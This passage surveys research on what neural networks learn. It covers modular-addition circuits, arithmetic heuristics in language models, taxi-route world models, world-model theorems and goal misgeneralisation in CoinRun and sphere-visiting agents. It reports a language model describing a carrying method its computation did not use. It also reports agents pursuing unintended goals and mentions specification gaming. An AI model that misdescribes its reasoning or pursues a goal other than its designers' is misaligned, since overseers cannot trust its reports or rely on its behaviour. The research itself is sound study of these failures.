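- sin(w(a+b)) = (−0.87 × −0.87) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 1

This is the point at 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. The next table shows the scores of all twelve answers at this frequency and at *k* = 5, where each hour is 150 degrees.

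| Answers | Score, *k* = 1 | Score, *k* = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 and 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 and 7 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 10 and 8 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer leads by only 0.13 at either frequency alone, but by 1 when the two are combined. Combining frequencies matters more for the network than for the clock. With 113 positions, the best wrong answers at any single frequency score 0.998, so a tiny error could put one of them first. These wrong answers differ from one frequency to another, so combining frequencies increases the right answer's lead. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

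### Removing parts of the network

The network could have waves in its weights without using them to add, so Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the computation and measured the loss, which is low when the network gives the right answer a high probability. The intact network had a loss of 0.00000024. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the loss much higher, while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70 percent.

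They also looked one stage earlier, at the 512 units that feed the output scores. On their account, only ten combinations of these units should matter, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the loss. Removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

These tests show that the network differs from Hahn and Chater's planets, whose orbits follow laws that the planets don't use. The sines and cosines are inside the network, and its answers depend on them. But nobody stated them as an instruction, so the network has a rule-like procedure but no explicit rule.

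### What happened during the delay

Nanda and colleagues then repeated the removals on the network at earlier stages of training. In the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the five frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 epochs, its answers to the training pairs depended increasingly on those frequencies, while its test loss hardly changed. The test loss fell only in the next few thousand epochs, as the memorised answers disappeared. The network had therefore largely learned the procedure before any test on new pairs could show it.

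Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Adding by angles solves the task with smaller weights than memorising does, so weight decay favours it. Weight decay was part of the inductive bias. Without it or a similar constraint, their networks never generalised. Power and colleagues' division network did generalise without weight decay, perhaps because it learnt from small batches of examples, which add noise to training.

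The measurements don't forecast when a network will generalise, because they track five frequencies that the researchers identified from the finished network. The researchers say they have no general way to predict when the jump will come.

### A different procedure with the same accuracy

A network can also get every sum right using another procedure. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. The standard kind learnt to add by angles, a procedure they call the Clock. In the other kind, they fixed the attention step so that it could not vary with the input. This makes it difficult to multiply two inputs together, as the Clock requires, and the network learnt a different procedure, which they call the Pizza.

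The Pizza procedure also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between the two points. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the slice the midpoint falls in. The method works badly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the slices meet. The Pizza's score is the Clock's score multiplied by |cos(w(a−b)/2)|. On the twelve-hour clock with *k* = 1, the Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for 8 + 7, 9 + 6 and 10 + 5, while the Pizza gives it 0.97, 0.71 and 0.26.

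Someone who knows which procedure a network uses can therefore predict which sums it is most likely to get wrong. Zhong and colleagues checked this by removing parts of the Pizza and Clock networks, both of which were perfectly accurate when intact. When they reduced the Pizza network to a single circle, its overall accuracy dropped to 32.8 percent, and it fell to zero at particular differences between the two numbers, as the formula implies. With three circles its accuracy was 91.4 percent, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another. The Clock network scored 100 percent with three circles, and its accuracy did not depend on the difference.

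Zhong and colleagues then trained many more networks with attention set between the two extremes. Networks tended to learn the Clock when they had more attention and the Pizza when they had less, with a fairly sharp boundary that also depended on the network's width. But among networks that got every held-back sum right, only 34 percent of those with one layer arranged the numbers in clean circles, and between 6 and 12 percent of those with two to four layers did. The researchers left largely unexplained how the other networks did addition.

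*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. (On a twelve-hour clock, the only hour that leaves 0 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4 is 3 o'clock.) Each group of units narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced candidates, and the right answer is the one on which the groups agree. Clock and Pizza can still be described as different procedures, because whether two networks use the same procedure depends on the level of description, as with Hahn and Chater's point about rules.

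All these procedures are exact within a narrow range. A network trained on 30 percent of the table can complete the rest, but the new pairs contain only numbers that appeared in the training pairs. It cannot add 113 to anything, because it has no input symbol for 113. It also would not work with another modulus, because its angles are fractions of a circle divided into 113 parts. For example, the network of Nanda and colleagues would output 70 for 50 + 20, although the correct result modulo 59 is 11.

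### How language models add

Language models learn arithmetic from sums scattered through ordinary text, and researchers have found less tidy methods inside them. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models solve short problems such as 226 − 68. In the smaller Llama model, which they describe in most detail, every number up to 1,000 is a single token, the unit of text that a model reads and writes.

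Nikankin and colleagues first located the parts that matter by taking problems the model answered correctly and replacing the activity of one part at a time with its activity on a different problem. About 200 units in each of the model's later layers, or 1.5 percent, were enough to account for most of the correct answers. Each of these units tends to respond to a simple pattern. One, for example, responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even. Many units together raise the score of 158 above the rest, though no single unit picks it out. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". An automatic procedure matched 91 percent of the important units to at least one type of heuristic they had defined.

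When the researchers switched off all the units of one type, accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other problems fell by less. This moderate drop is consistent with several heuristics supporting each answer. In Pythia, which has public copies from different stages of training, the heuristics built up gradually, and the researchers found no sign that they had replaced an earlier mechanism. Nanda and colleagues' network, by contrast, switched from memorising to using angles.

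It is hard to predict from the heuristics which sums the model will get wrong. On average, more heuristic units applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right, though on the wrong ones they pushed slightly less strongly towards the right answer. The classification also depends on categories that people chose after looking at the units. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models which read numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

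In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models, adds 36 and 59. They trained a substitute for parts of the model, built from components that are easier to interpret, and traced the calculation through those components. One path estimates the sum at about 92. A parallel path finds the last digit using what amounts to a memorised addition table, in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Together the two paths produce 95.

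They tested this account by changing the activity of these components. Suppressing the signal for a number ending in 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the model had kept the rough size and added 9 to 9. Suppressing the signal for the 9 gave 91, but by the same reasoning it should have given 92, so the account is incomplete. The table entry for 6 and 9 was also active in unexpected places, such as when the model completed the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That year is 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the first volume. Swapping in the entry for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998.

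When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. The tracing showed no sign of that method, so a model's own explanation is a poor guide to how it will handle other sums.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) claims to find more order. It reports that three language models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by a version of the Clock. The helix combines circles like those in the small networks with a straight line for size. At some layers, a helix for *a* + *b* with nine adjustable numbers described the model's internal state better than a general-purpose summary with 27 dimensions. This is partly compatible with the other two studies, since a unit that responds to results ending in 5 could be detecting a position on a circle. But Nikankin and colleagues had already argued that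 the wave patterns found in earlier work are only part of the mechanism. A good fit to the internal state also doesn't show how the model combines the helices for *a* and *b* into the one for *a* + *b*.

### Longer numbers

The school method works for numbers of any length because it repeats one small step for every column, but a bag of heuristics for numbers up to 1,000 is not guaranteed to work on longer ones. Testing a model on longer numbers should therefore show whether it has learnt a general procedure. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) ran this test on publicly released language models, posing 100 sums of two random numbers for every length from 1 to 100 digits. It scored leniently, counting a response as correct if any number in it was the right answer. As the numbers grew, accuracy fell well below 100 percent for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution. Most models already got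 a noticeable share of the sums wrong at 20 digits.

*AI-rithmetic* concludes that current designs, data and training methods are not enough for a model to learn to add accurately. The results support this, but they don't show that the models lack a general procedure. If a model used the school method and got each digit right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would get 82 percent of 20-digit sums right and 37 percent of 100-digit sums. A model with no general method could show a similar decline in accuracy. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to examine which digits are wrong or look inside the model.

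Researchers can control the length of the numbers that small networks see in training. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained Mamba, a design that reads its input in order and keeps a memory of fixed size, on sums of five-digit numbers. Networks that gave the answer directly were perfect at five digits but generalised little or not at all to longer numbers, whether they wrote the answer forwards or backwards. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) found that longer training was associated with better results on longer numbers, for both addition and multiplication, so a network that fails may improve with more training.

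Writing out intermediate steps before answering can help a model make up for some of these weaknesses, because it replaces one unfamiliar calculation with many small ones that may each resemble something in training. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), language models did very well on addition with or without such reasoning. On multiplication and division, they did very poorly when they answered directly, and improved only when they first wrote between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for a single calculation.

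A model that can run code no longer needs an accurate internal procedure for addition, but it has to call the tool and copy the numbers correctly. *AI-rithmetic* traces the remaining errors of Gemini with code execution to failures in these two steps. In the Mamba experiments, one network used a calculator by writing out a single addition command. It too was perfect at five digits but generalised little or not at all to longer numbers, presumably because it had not learnt to copy them into the command. The main experiment of *To Infinity and Beyond* instead let the network work through a sum step by step with an external memory, and the paper credits this kind of tool use with making longer sums possible. Another network, which had to predict the memory's replies itself as part of its written reasoning, did poorly even at five digits.

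Perfect accuracy on five-digit addition therefore could not show whether a network would add six-digit numbers correctly. The transformer trained on sums modulo 113 scored equally well, and only by analysing its internal computations did researchers establish that it had learned an exact procedure that nobody had programmed.

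## Manhattan taxi routes: correct turns from an incorrect map

Researchers can check a network's directions against a street map, just as they can check its sums against an addition table. They know which turns are legal at each corner and where each turn leads, so they can test whether a network that gives good directions has also learnt the map. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this for Manhattan in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. Most of their tests use only the network's outputs, unlike the work that recovered an adding procedure from a network's weights.

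Vafa and colleagues took the pick-up and drop-off points of taxi rides from early 2014 and computed the routes themselves, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. One set of routes contains the shortest path for each ride, about 2.9 million paths. Another contains 31 million paths that are shortest after the length of each street is changed at random to imitate traffic. The last set contains 91 million random walks, which aren't based on the taxi rides but start at any intersection and take legal turns at random. Each route consists of a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, such as "east, north, north". The researchers trained a transformer on each set to predict the next item in a route, without giving it a map.

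All three networks did very well on the usual measures of whether a network has learnt a map, even though the maps they had learnt were incorrect. The turn they ranked highest was legal almost 100 percent of the time. When they planned routes between pairs of places that were not in the training data, between 96 and 99 percent of the routes were legal, and the network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97 percent of the pairs. A probe, which is a simple model trained to read a network's internal activity, correctly identified the current intersection more than 90 percent of the time.

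### Two tests on a small grid

In a town with a five-by-five grid of intersections and two-way streets, the routes "east, north" and "north, east" from the south-west corner lead to the same intersection, so the same continuations are legal after both. The compression test checks whether a network accepts the same continuations after two routes that end at the same place and have the same destination still ahead. Vafa and colleagues counted a turn as accepted if the network gave it a probability above 1 percent. The network fails if it accepts even one continuation after one route but rejects it after the other.

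The distinction test compares routes that end at different places. All four directions are legal both at the centre of the grid and at the intersection one block east, so distinguishing the two places takes more than one turn. For example, "east, east" is legal from the centre but runs off the grid from the other intersection. The test finds sequences like this and checks whether the network accepts them at one place and rejects them at the other.

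A policy can fail both tests and still choose legal turns nearly all the time. Suppose a policy with no map moves around a 100-by-100 grid, picking at random any direction except straight back. Only the edges can make its choice illegal, so about 98.7 percent of its turns are legal, averaged over all intersections. But it never goes south after "east, north" and never goes west after "north, east", although both routes end at the same place. It also accepts the same continuations at the centre as next to the edge, if it arrived at both from the same direction. Vafa and colleagues give a similar example using Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because the columns are almost never full.

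Manhattan leaves less room for error than these examples, because only two of the eight compass directions are legal at a typical intersection. The taxi networks must therefore have learnt a lot about where they were. But the next-turn measure checks only the turn the network rates most likely, on routes like those in training, so it provides little evidence about unusual turns or what follows them.

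In the next table, the distinction column shows the share of telling continuations, like "east, east" above, that the network treated correctly. The last three columns show the share of routes that stayed legal when the researchers forced random detours, described below.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Compression | Distinction | No detours | 1% detours | 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
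| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The low distinction scores are partly a result of the task. A network trained on shortest paths would reject a legal turn that leads away from the destination even if it had a perfect map. The task does not explain the network's poor compression score, because the best route onward from an intersection does not depend on how the driver got there.

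The scores also depend on the 1 percent threshold. At a threshold of 0.01 percent, the random-walk network scores 0.79 on compression and 0.97 on distinction, much closer to the scores of a network that knows the map. The networks trained on shortest paths still score below 0.4 on both tests, so the evidence that they lack a correct map is stronger.

### Drawing the map

To show what the failures look like, Vafa and colleagues had each network produce 6,400 routes between randomly chosen intersections, and wrote a program to draw the map that these routes imply. The program kept the real intersections and used real streets wherever it could. When a route included an illegal turn, the program added a false street, choosing the one that allowed the largest number of the route's later turns. It could not draw a street longer than half a mile or let more than four streets leave an intersection.

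Even the random-walk network produced a map that looked little like Manhattan. Some streets have impossible directions, such as one that leaves to the north-west but faces east, and others would need flyovers to cross the streets below. To check whether a few wrong directions could make a correct map look this bad, the researchers drew another map from correct routes, after adding random errors at the network's error rate. This map was much closer to the real one.

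The drawing summarizes the network's routes and should not be taken for a picture stored inside it. For the random-walk network, the program could not fit 1,987 of the 6,400 routes onto any map that met its limits. Vafa and colleagues tried other limits, and all the resulting maps were incoherent. Choosing intersections at random was a mild distribution shift, which lowered the share of legal routes from over 95 percent to between 65 and 80 percent.

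### Forced turns

The researchers used detours to test whether an incorrect map matters for giving directions. While a network was planning a route, they replaced some of its turns with other legal turns from which the destination could still be reached. When each turn had a 10 percent chance of being replaced, the network trained on shortest paths completed only 8 percent of its routes legally. The network trained on random walks was unaffected at that rate, and still completed 74 percent of its routes when the chance was 75 percent.

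When each turn had a 1 percent chance of being replaced with the legal turn that the network ranked lowest, 66 percent of routes stayed legal. The shortest paths in the training data are about 40 turns long, so about two thirds of routes would contain no replacement (0.99⁴⁰ = 0.67). This rough estimate suggests that one forced turn was usually enough to make a route fail.

An engineer who had read the training data could have suspected this, because a shortest path never contains a wrong turn followed by a recovery, while a random walk contains many aimless turns. The near-perfect score on next turns did not reveal the problem, but the compression and distinction tests did, since the random-walk network ranked first on them. Three networks are too few to show how well such tests predict failures in general.

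Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello. They tested two existing transformers, one trained on championship games and the other on computer-generated games. Both nearly always chose legal moves, but the championship network scored 0.00 on compression and the other scored 0.98. When the researchers replaced one move in ten with another legal move, the championship network finished 5 percent of its games legally and the other finished 97 percent. Transformers can therefore learn the structure of a game almost completely if the training data cover enough of it. Expert games cover less because experts avoid most legal moves.

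### Good orbits, wrong forces

A street map can be written as a list of places and connections. Three of the five researchers later turned to physics, where a world model would be a set of laws. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. The network learnt to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier ones. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position.

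Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits very accurately, using ellipses and no concept of gravitational force. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained why the ellipses occur and applied to many other problems. It gives the force between a planet and its star as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers wanted to know whether their network had got as far as Newton. They reasoned that a network which represents orbits in terms of masses, distances and velocities should learn to predict forces from few examples, so they fine-tuned it on true forces and tested it on others.

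The predictions were poor. To see what law they implied, the researchers used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. As a check, the researchers also made predictions with a very simple method that is given the true masses, positions and velocities and copies from the two most similar known cases. The same program recovered Newton's law from these predictions all five times.

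The strange formulas are weak evidence that the network uses five different laws, because a formula search returns some formula for any set of bad predictions. The network also could not have worked out a planet's mass from its positions, because that mass hardly affects the orbit when the star is far heavier. The researchers reduced this problem by including two true forces from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the implied law was still wrong. However, they cite work from 2023 in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built in did recover the law of gravity from orbits.

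A network can predict positions without learning forces, and legal turns on familiar routes without learning a full map. An experiment with Othello in the same paper shows more directly what a network learns instead. The researchers fine-tuned a network that had learnt to predict moves so that it would reproduce the board. The boards it produced often contained errors, but they frequently allowed the same legal moves as the correct boards. The network had learnt enough about the board to work out legal next moves, which was all its original training required.

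A transformer that had first learnt to predict moves could still use its knowledge of the board for other tasks. After fine-tuning, it correctly judged which colour had more pieces 96 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for a transformer without that training. So these networks have partial models of the game, and the tests mainly show which parts are missing.

### When an agent must have a world model

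Two theorems by researchers at Google DeepMind seem to conflict with this finding. They state that an agent that performs well enough across a wide enough range of conditions must contain a world model that others can recover from its behaviour.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that observes part of its environment, makes one decision and receives a score. The theorem has three main premises:

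- The decision does not change the parts of the environment that affect the score. A program that labels X-rays meets this condition, since its label does not alter the patient.
- No single policy is best in every version of the environment.
- The agent scores close to the maximum after any of a very large set of changes to the environment, without retraining, as long as it knows which change has occurred. The set includes changing any variable, and random mixtures of such changes.

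For almost all environments of this kind, the agent's decisions then determine a causal model of all the variables that affect the score. The model specifies which variables influence which others and with what probabilities. It is exact if the agent is perfect, and for a slightly imperfect agent the error grows in proportion to how far its score falls short. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a good causal model is enough to find good policies after such changes.

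The proof relies on finding the point where the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent scores a point for carrying an umbrella in the rain or leaving it at home on a dry day. An experimenter tells it that a machine will force rain with probability *q* and otherwise leave the weather alone. If the natural chance of rain is *p*, the total chance is *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*, and a perfect agent takes the umbrella once this passes one half. The experimenter raises *q* gradually and sees the agent switch at 0.375. Since 0.375 + 0.625*p* = 0.5, the experimenter can infer from the agent's decisions alone that the natural chance of rain is 0.2. Repeating this while forcing clouds to appear or disappear would show whether clouds affect the rain.

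Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace changes of environment with changes of goal. Their agent acts repeatedly in an environment with finitely many states, all of them visible to it. It can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between sequences, such as "repair the machine or find an engineer". The theorem assumes that for every goal with up to *n* sub-goals in a row, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An observer can then estimate the probability *P* of any transition from the agent's policy, with an error of at most

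√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with probability 0.9 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.14 if *n* is 11 and 0.045 if *n* is 101. Agents that can handle longer goals therefore contain more accurate models.

This proof also relies on finding a switch, and it uses goals that offer two incompatible options. Suppose a robot will push a sticky door 100 times. With its first action, it has to commit to the door opening either at most *k* times or more than *k* times, and it succeeds if that outcome occurs. A capable robot commits to the likelier outcome. If its choice changes when *k* is about 70, each push must open the door with a probability of about 0.7.

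The theorem shows only that the policy contains this information. Richens and colleagues note that it does not show whether the agent uses the information to plan.

### Do the taxi networks meet the premises?

The table below compares the premises with the taxi networks.

| Premise | Taxi networks |
|---|---|
| 2024: decisions do not affect the environment | Fails, because every turn changes the taxi's position |
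| 2024: the best policy depends on the environment | Holds, because closing a street changes the best route |
| 2024: the agent does well after every change, if it knows of the change | Fails, because the networks have no input for a closed street |
| 2025: the environment is finite, visible and unchanging, and every state is reachable | Roughly holds, because the map is fixed and the start and past turns determine the position |
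| 2025: the agent has some success with every goal, including sequences and choices | Fails, because the networks accept only a single destination |

The first failure may matter least, because Richens and Everitt expected their result to extend to decisions that affect the environment. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a paper whose title claims the result holds "even under mediation", meaning in tasks of this kind. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) pursues related theorems about robust decisions under uncertainty, a natural next step since the 2025 theorem covers only environments that the agent can see completely.

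The networks' narrow range of goals matters much more. A trip to one destination counts as a single sub-goal, however many turns it takes, so *n* = 1 and the formula gives no useful limit on the error. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at goals that are decided by its next action, even though nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from its policy.

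With a wider range of goals, the theorem would require a network to contain the exact map if it had even a modest chance of success at every goal made up of two sub-goals, such as "go to the station, then to the museum". This is because each turn on a street map always leads to the same place, so every transition probability is 0 or 1, and the formula gives an error of zero.

The theorems describe agents that can handle almost any goal or change, while the taxi networks had to handle one kind of request on familiar routes, so the theorems and the taxi results do not conflict. A policy needs only as much structure as its training tasks require. Predicting shortest paths requires little knowledge of what happens after a wrong turn. The network trained on random walks, which require more of this knowledge, came closer to the real map and coped better with detours.

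The theorems' premises are sufficient for a world model, but an agent may contain a good one without meeting them. Richens and colleagues tested this in a small random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorems' guarantee was useless. The researchers still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learnt to handle longer goals. A network that fails on some routes could therefore contain most of a map.

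An observer can also use the 2025 theorem to make a limited forecast. If the theorem's procedure is applied to a policy and the resulting map is wrong by more than the formula allows, the policy must fall short of the assumed success rate on at least one goal in the range. The theorem does not identify which goal, so the observer still has to look for the failure, as Vafa and colleagues did by forcing turns.

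## Coins and coloured objects: which goal an agent pursues in a new maze

A single forced turn usually made the taxi networks give illegal directions, but an agent can also handle a new situation without breaking down and still go to the wrong place. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play it from the pixels on the screen, using reinforcement learning, in which a training program makes actions more likely if they lead to reward. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

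A program generated 100,000 different training levels, so the agents could not rely on a memorised sequence of jumps and learnt to get past monsters and obstacles in general. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin at a random place within the agents' reach. The agents generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level, and this happened with several random seeds. In every training level, running right and running to the coin had led to the same place, so training had rewarded both equally.

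An agent that ignores the coin will still pick it up fairly often, because the coin may lie in its path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (*CoinRun*, 2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It collected the coin in 59.13 percent of them. A simple program that kept moving right and jumped at random collected it in 55.50 percent. Armstrong and colleagues think the small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level, their agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lay in view behind the agent.

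The agents might have learnt to move right or to head for the wall at the end of the level. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The agent reached this wall 114 times and went straight through every time, which fits "move right". But the agent's critic, a second output that the training method uses to estimate how much reward is still to come, had learnt something different. Its estimates were highest at the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. Anyone using the critic to forecast the agent's behaviour would have wrongly expected it to stop at the wall.

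When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agents went for the coin much more often in the test, and doing so in more levels helped further. In a related experiment, a mouse learnt to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and ran to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. When the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training, the mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

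### A partner who leads the wrong way

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an unintended failure in an agent that other researchers had trained to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world full of obstacles. The correct order changed between episodes and was not given to the agent at the start. The agent received a reward for visiting a correct sphere and a penalty for visiting an incorrect one. In training, it sometimes had a partner, a simple program that visited the spheres in the right order and might disappear partway through. The agent learnt to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner disappeared.

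Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it and collected repeated penalties, scoring far worse than a policy that moves at random. Its inputs included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to detect the problem. But every partner in training had visited the spheres in a correct order, so the agent had never needed to stop following one in response to a penalty.

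The training rewards were correct in both cases. The CoinRun agent received points only for the coin, and the other agent only for visiting spheres in the right order. Shah and colleagues contrast this with specification gaming, in which the designers reward the wrong thing and the system exploits their mistake.

### A wrong goal or a loss of competence

The sphere-visiting agent can also fail more simply, by losing competence. When Shah and colleagues turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. The agent that followed the misleading partner did worse because it still moved skilfully around obstacles. It scored far below zero, while an agent that is stuck or acts at random usually scores 0 or 1 in this world.

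Langosco and colleagues tried to make the distinction exact. In their definition, a policy shows goal misgeneralisation if it earns little reward in the new environment and its path looks more like the work of a goal-directed agent than of a "device", a policy that reacts to its surroundings without pursuing anything. For a path τ they compare two probabilities:

- p_agt(τ), the sum over all candidate goals *R* of η(R) × p(τ | R)
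- p_dev(τ), the sum over all candidate devices *d* of η(d) × p(τ | d)

Here η is the probability of each goal or device before the path is observed. Tests of the definition used a 20 by 20 grid and paths written to represent each kind of failure. One policy walked directly to where the goal had been in training. The negative logarithm of the path's probability was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation, which makes the agent explanation millions of times more likely. For a policy that wandered at random after its starting point had changed, the figures were 72 and 69, which favours the device explanation.

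These were clear cases, but Langosco and colleagues accept that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also points out that they never formally define what counts as low reward. Shah and colleagues' definition applies to any learning system, and also requires that the system be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that a little further tuning would make it do the task well. Otherwise, its failure is one of competence.

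Under either definition, a goal is a description of behaviour, and Shah and colleagues say that the system need not represent it internally. The description still helps with forecasting. Someone who has watched the agent in a few levels with the coin moved can predict with reasonable confidence what it will do in the next one. Knowing only the training levels is not enough to make that prediction, as with the robot vacuum cleaner and its simulator. Shah and colleagues concede that the idea of goal misgeneralisation does not predict which goal an agent will learn, and they expect a better understanding of inductive bias to help.

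### Why the rewards leave the goal open

Shah and colleagues show the problem with a small example that needs no neural network. An assistant books flights for a traveller, Alice. From her past choices, it learns weights for cost, number of stops and flying at night that always give the flight she chose the highest score. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, but the assistant happens to learn 1, −5 and 2. The table shows the scores for one of her past choices under both sets of weights.

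| Flight | Alice's weights | Assistant's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cost 7, non-stop, night (chosen) | −10 | 9 |
| Cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |

Both sets of weights give the first flight the highest score, because Alice's dislike of stops determined the choice. Suppose she then chooses between two non-stop flights, a day flight that costs 4 and a night flight that costs 9. Her own weights score them −4 and −12, while the assistant's score them 4 and 11, so the assistant books the expensive night flight.

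An agent can learn the wrong goal even when some training situations distinguish it from the right one, if those situations are rare. Suppose one CoinRun level in 1,000 has the coin somewhere other than the end, and an agent that always runs right collects it in 55 percent of those levels. The agent misses the coin in only 0.045 percent of all levels, so its average reward is almost perfect. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves a general result of this kind for training that maximises average reward. It proposes minimising the largest regret instead, where regret is the gap between the reward an agent gets in a situation and the best it could have got. The agent that runs right has a large regret in the unusual levels, however rare they are. The paper proves that training is robust to goal misgeneralisation if it comes close enough to this objective, but the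 training program would still have to find or generate the unusual levels.

An agent's own actions can also create a situation in which two possible goals lead to different behaviour. Shah and colleagues trained agents in a small world where apples bring a reward, monsters bring a penalty and shields destroy monsters. Some agents trained in episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always around. In a test of 200 steps, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then still chose shields over apples, although they had never received a reward for a shield. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had experienced the world without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on episodes of 200 steps.

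### Twelve objects and 276 choices

In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, so colour affected its choice more than shape did. Neither choice is clearly a mistake, because the goal in training was both yellow and a line.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this kind of choice in 298 agents. Each agent had 200 steps to reach an object in a maze of 8 by 8 squares, where each square had a 20 percent chance of being a wall. Reaching the object brought a reward of 1, and every other step brought a penalty of 0.1. The object was a cross, diamond, plus or ring in black, red or blue, which gives 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal, then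 made eight copies of each agent and trained one copy further on each of the eight red or black objects. The first analysis covered the 12 original agents and the 96 copies. A second analysis added 190 agents whose training mazes also contained a distractor, a second object that had no effect on the reward.

For the test, the researchers added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. They tested every agent on all 276 pairs of the resulting 24 objects, in 100 mazes per pair. For each pair, they recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither. In this experiment, an agent's preference means this set of frequencies.

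Most training mazes had contained only one object, so the agents might have chosen between two in no particular order. Brown and Young checked this with Elo scores, a method for ranking chess players. It gives each object a single number *V*, and the probability of choosing object A over object B is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

If A is 200 points above B, the agent should choose A 76 percent of the time. If B is also 200 points above C, the agent should choose A over C 91 percent of the time. No set of scores could fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. With near-ties excluded, they correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73 percent of the held-out pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The preferences were therefore largely coherent,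 although nothing in training had required this.

This figure measures how well someone can predict an agent's choices after seeing many of its other choices. It does not show that anyone could have predicted them from the agent's training.

### How an earlier goal affects a later one

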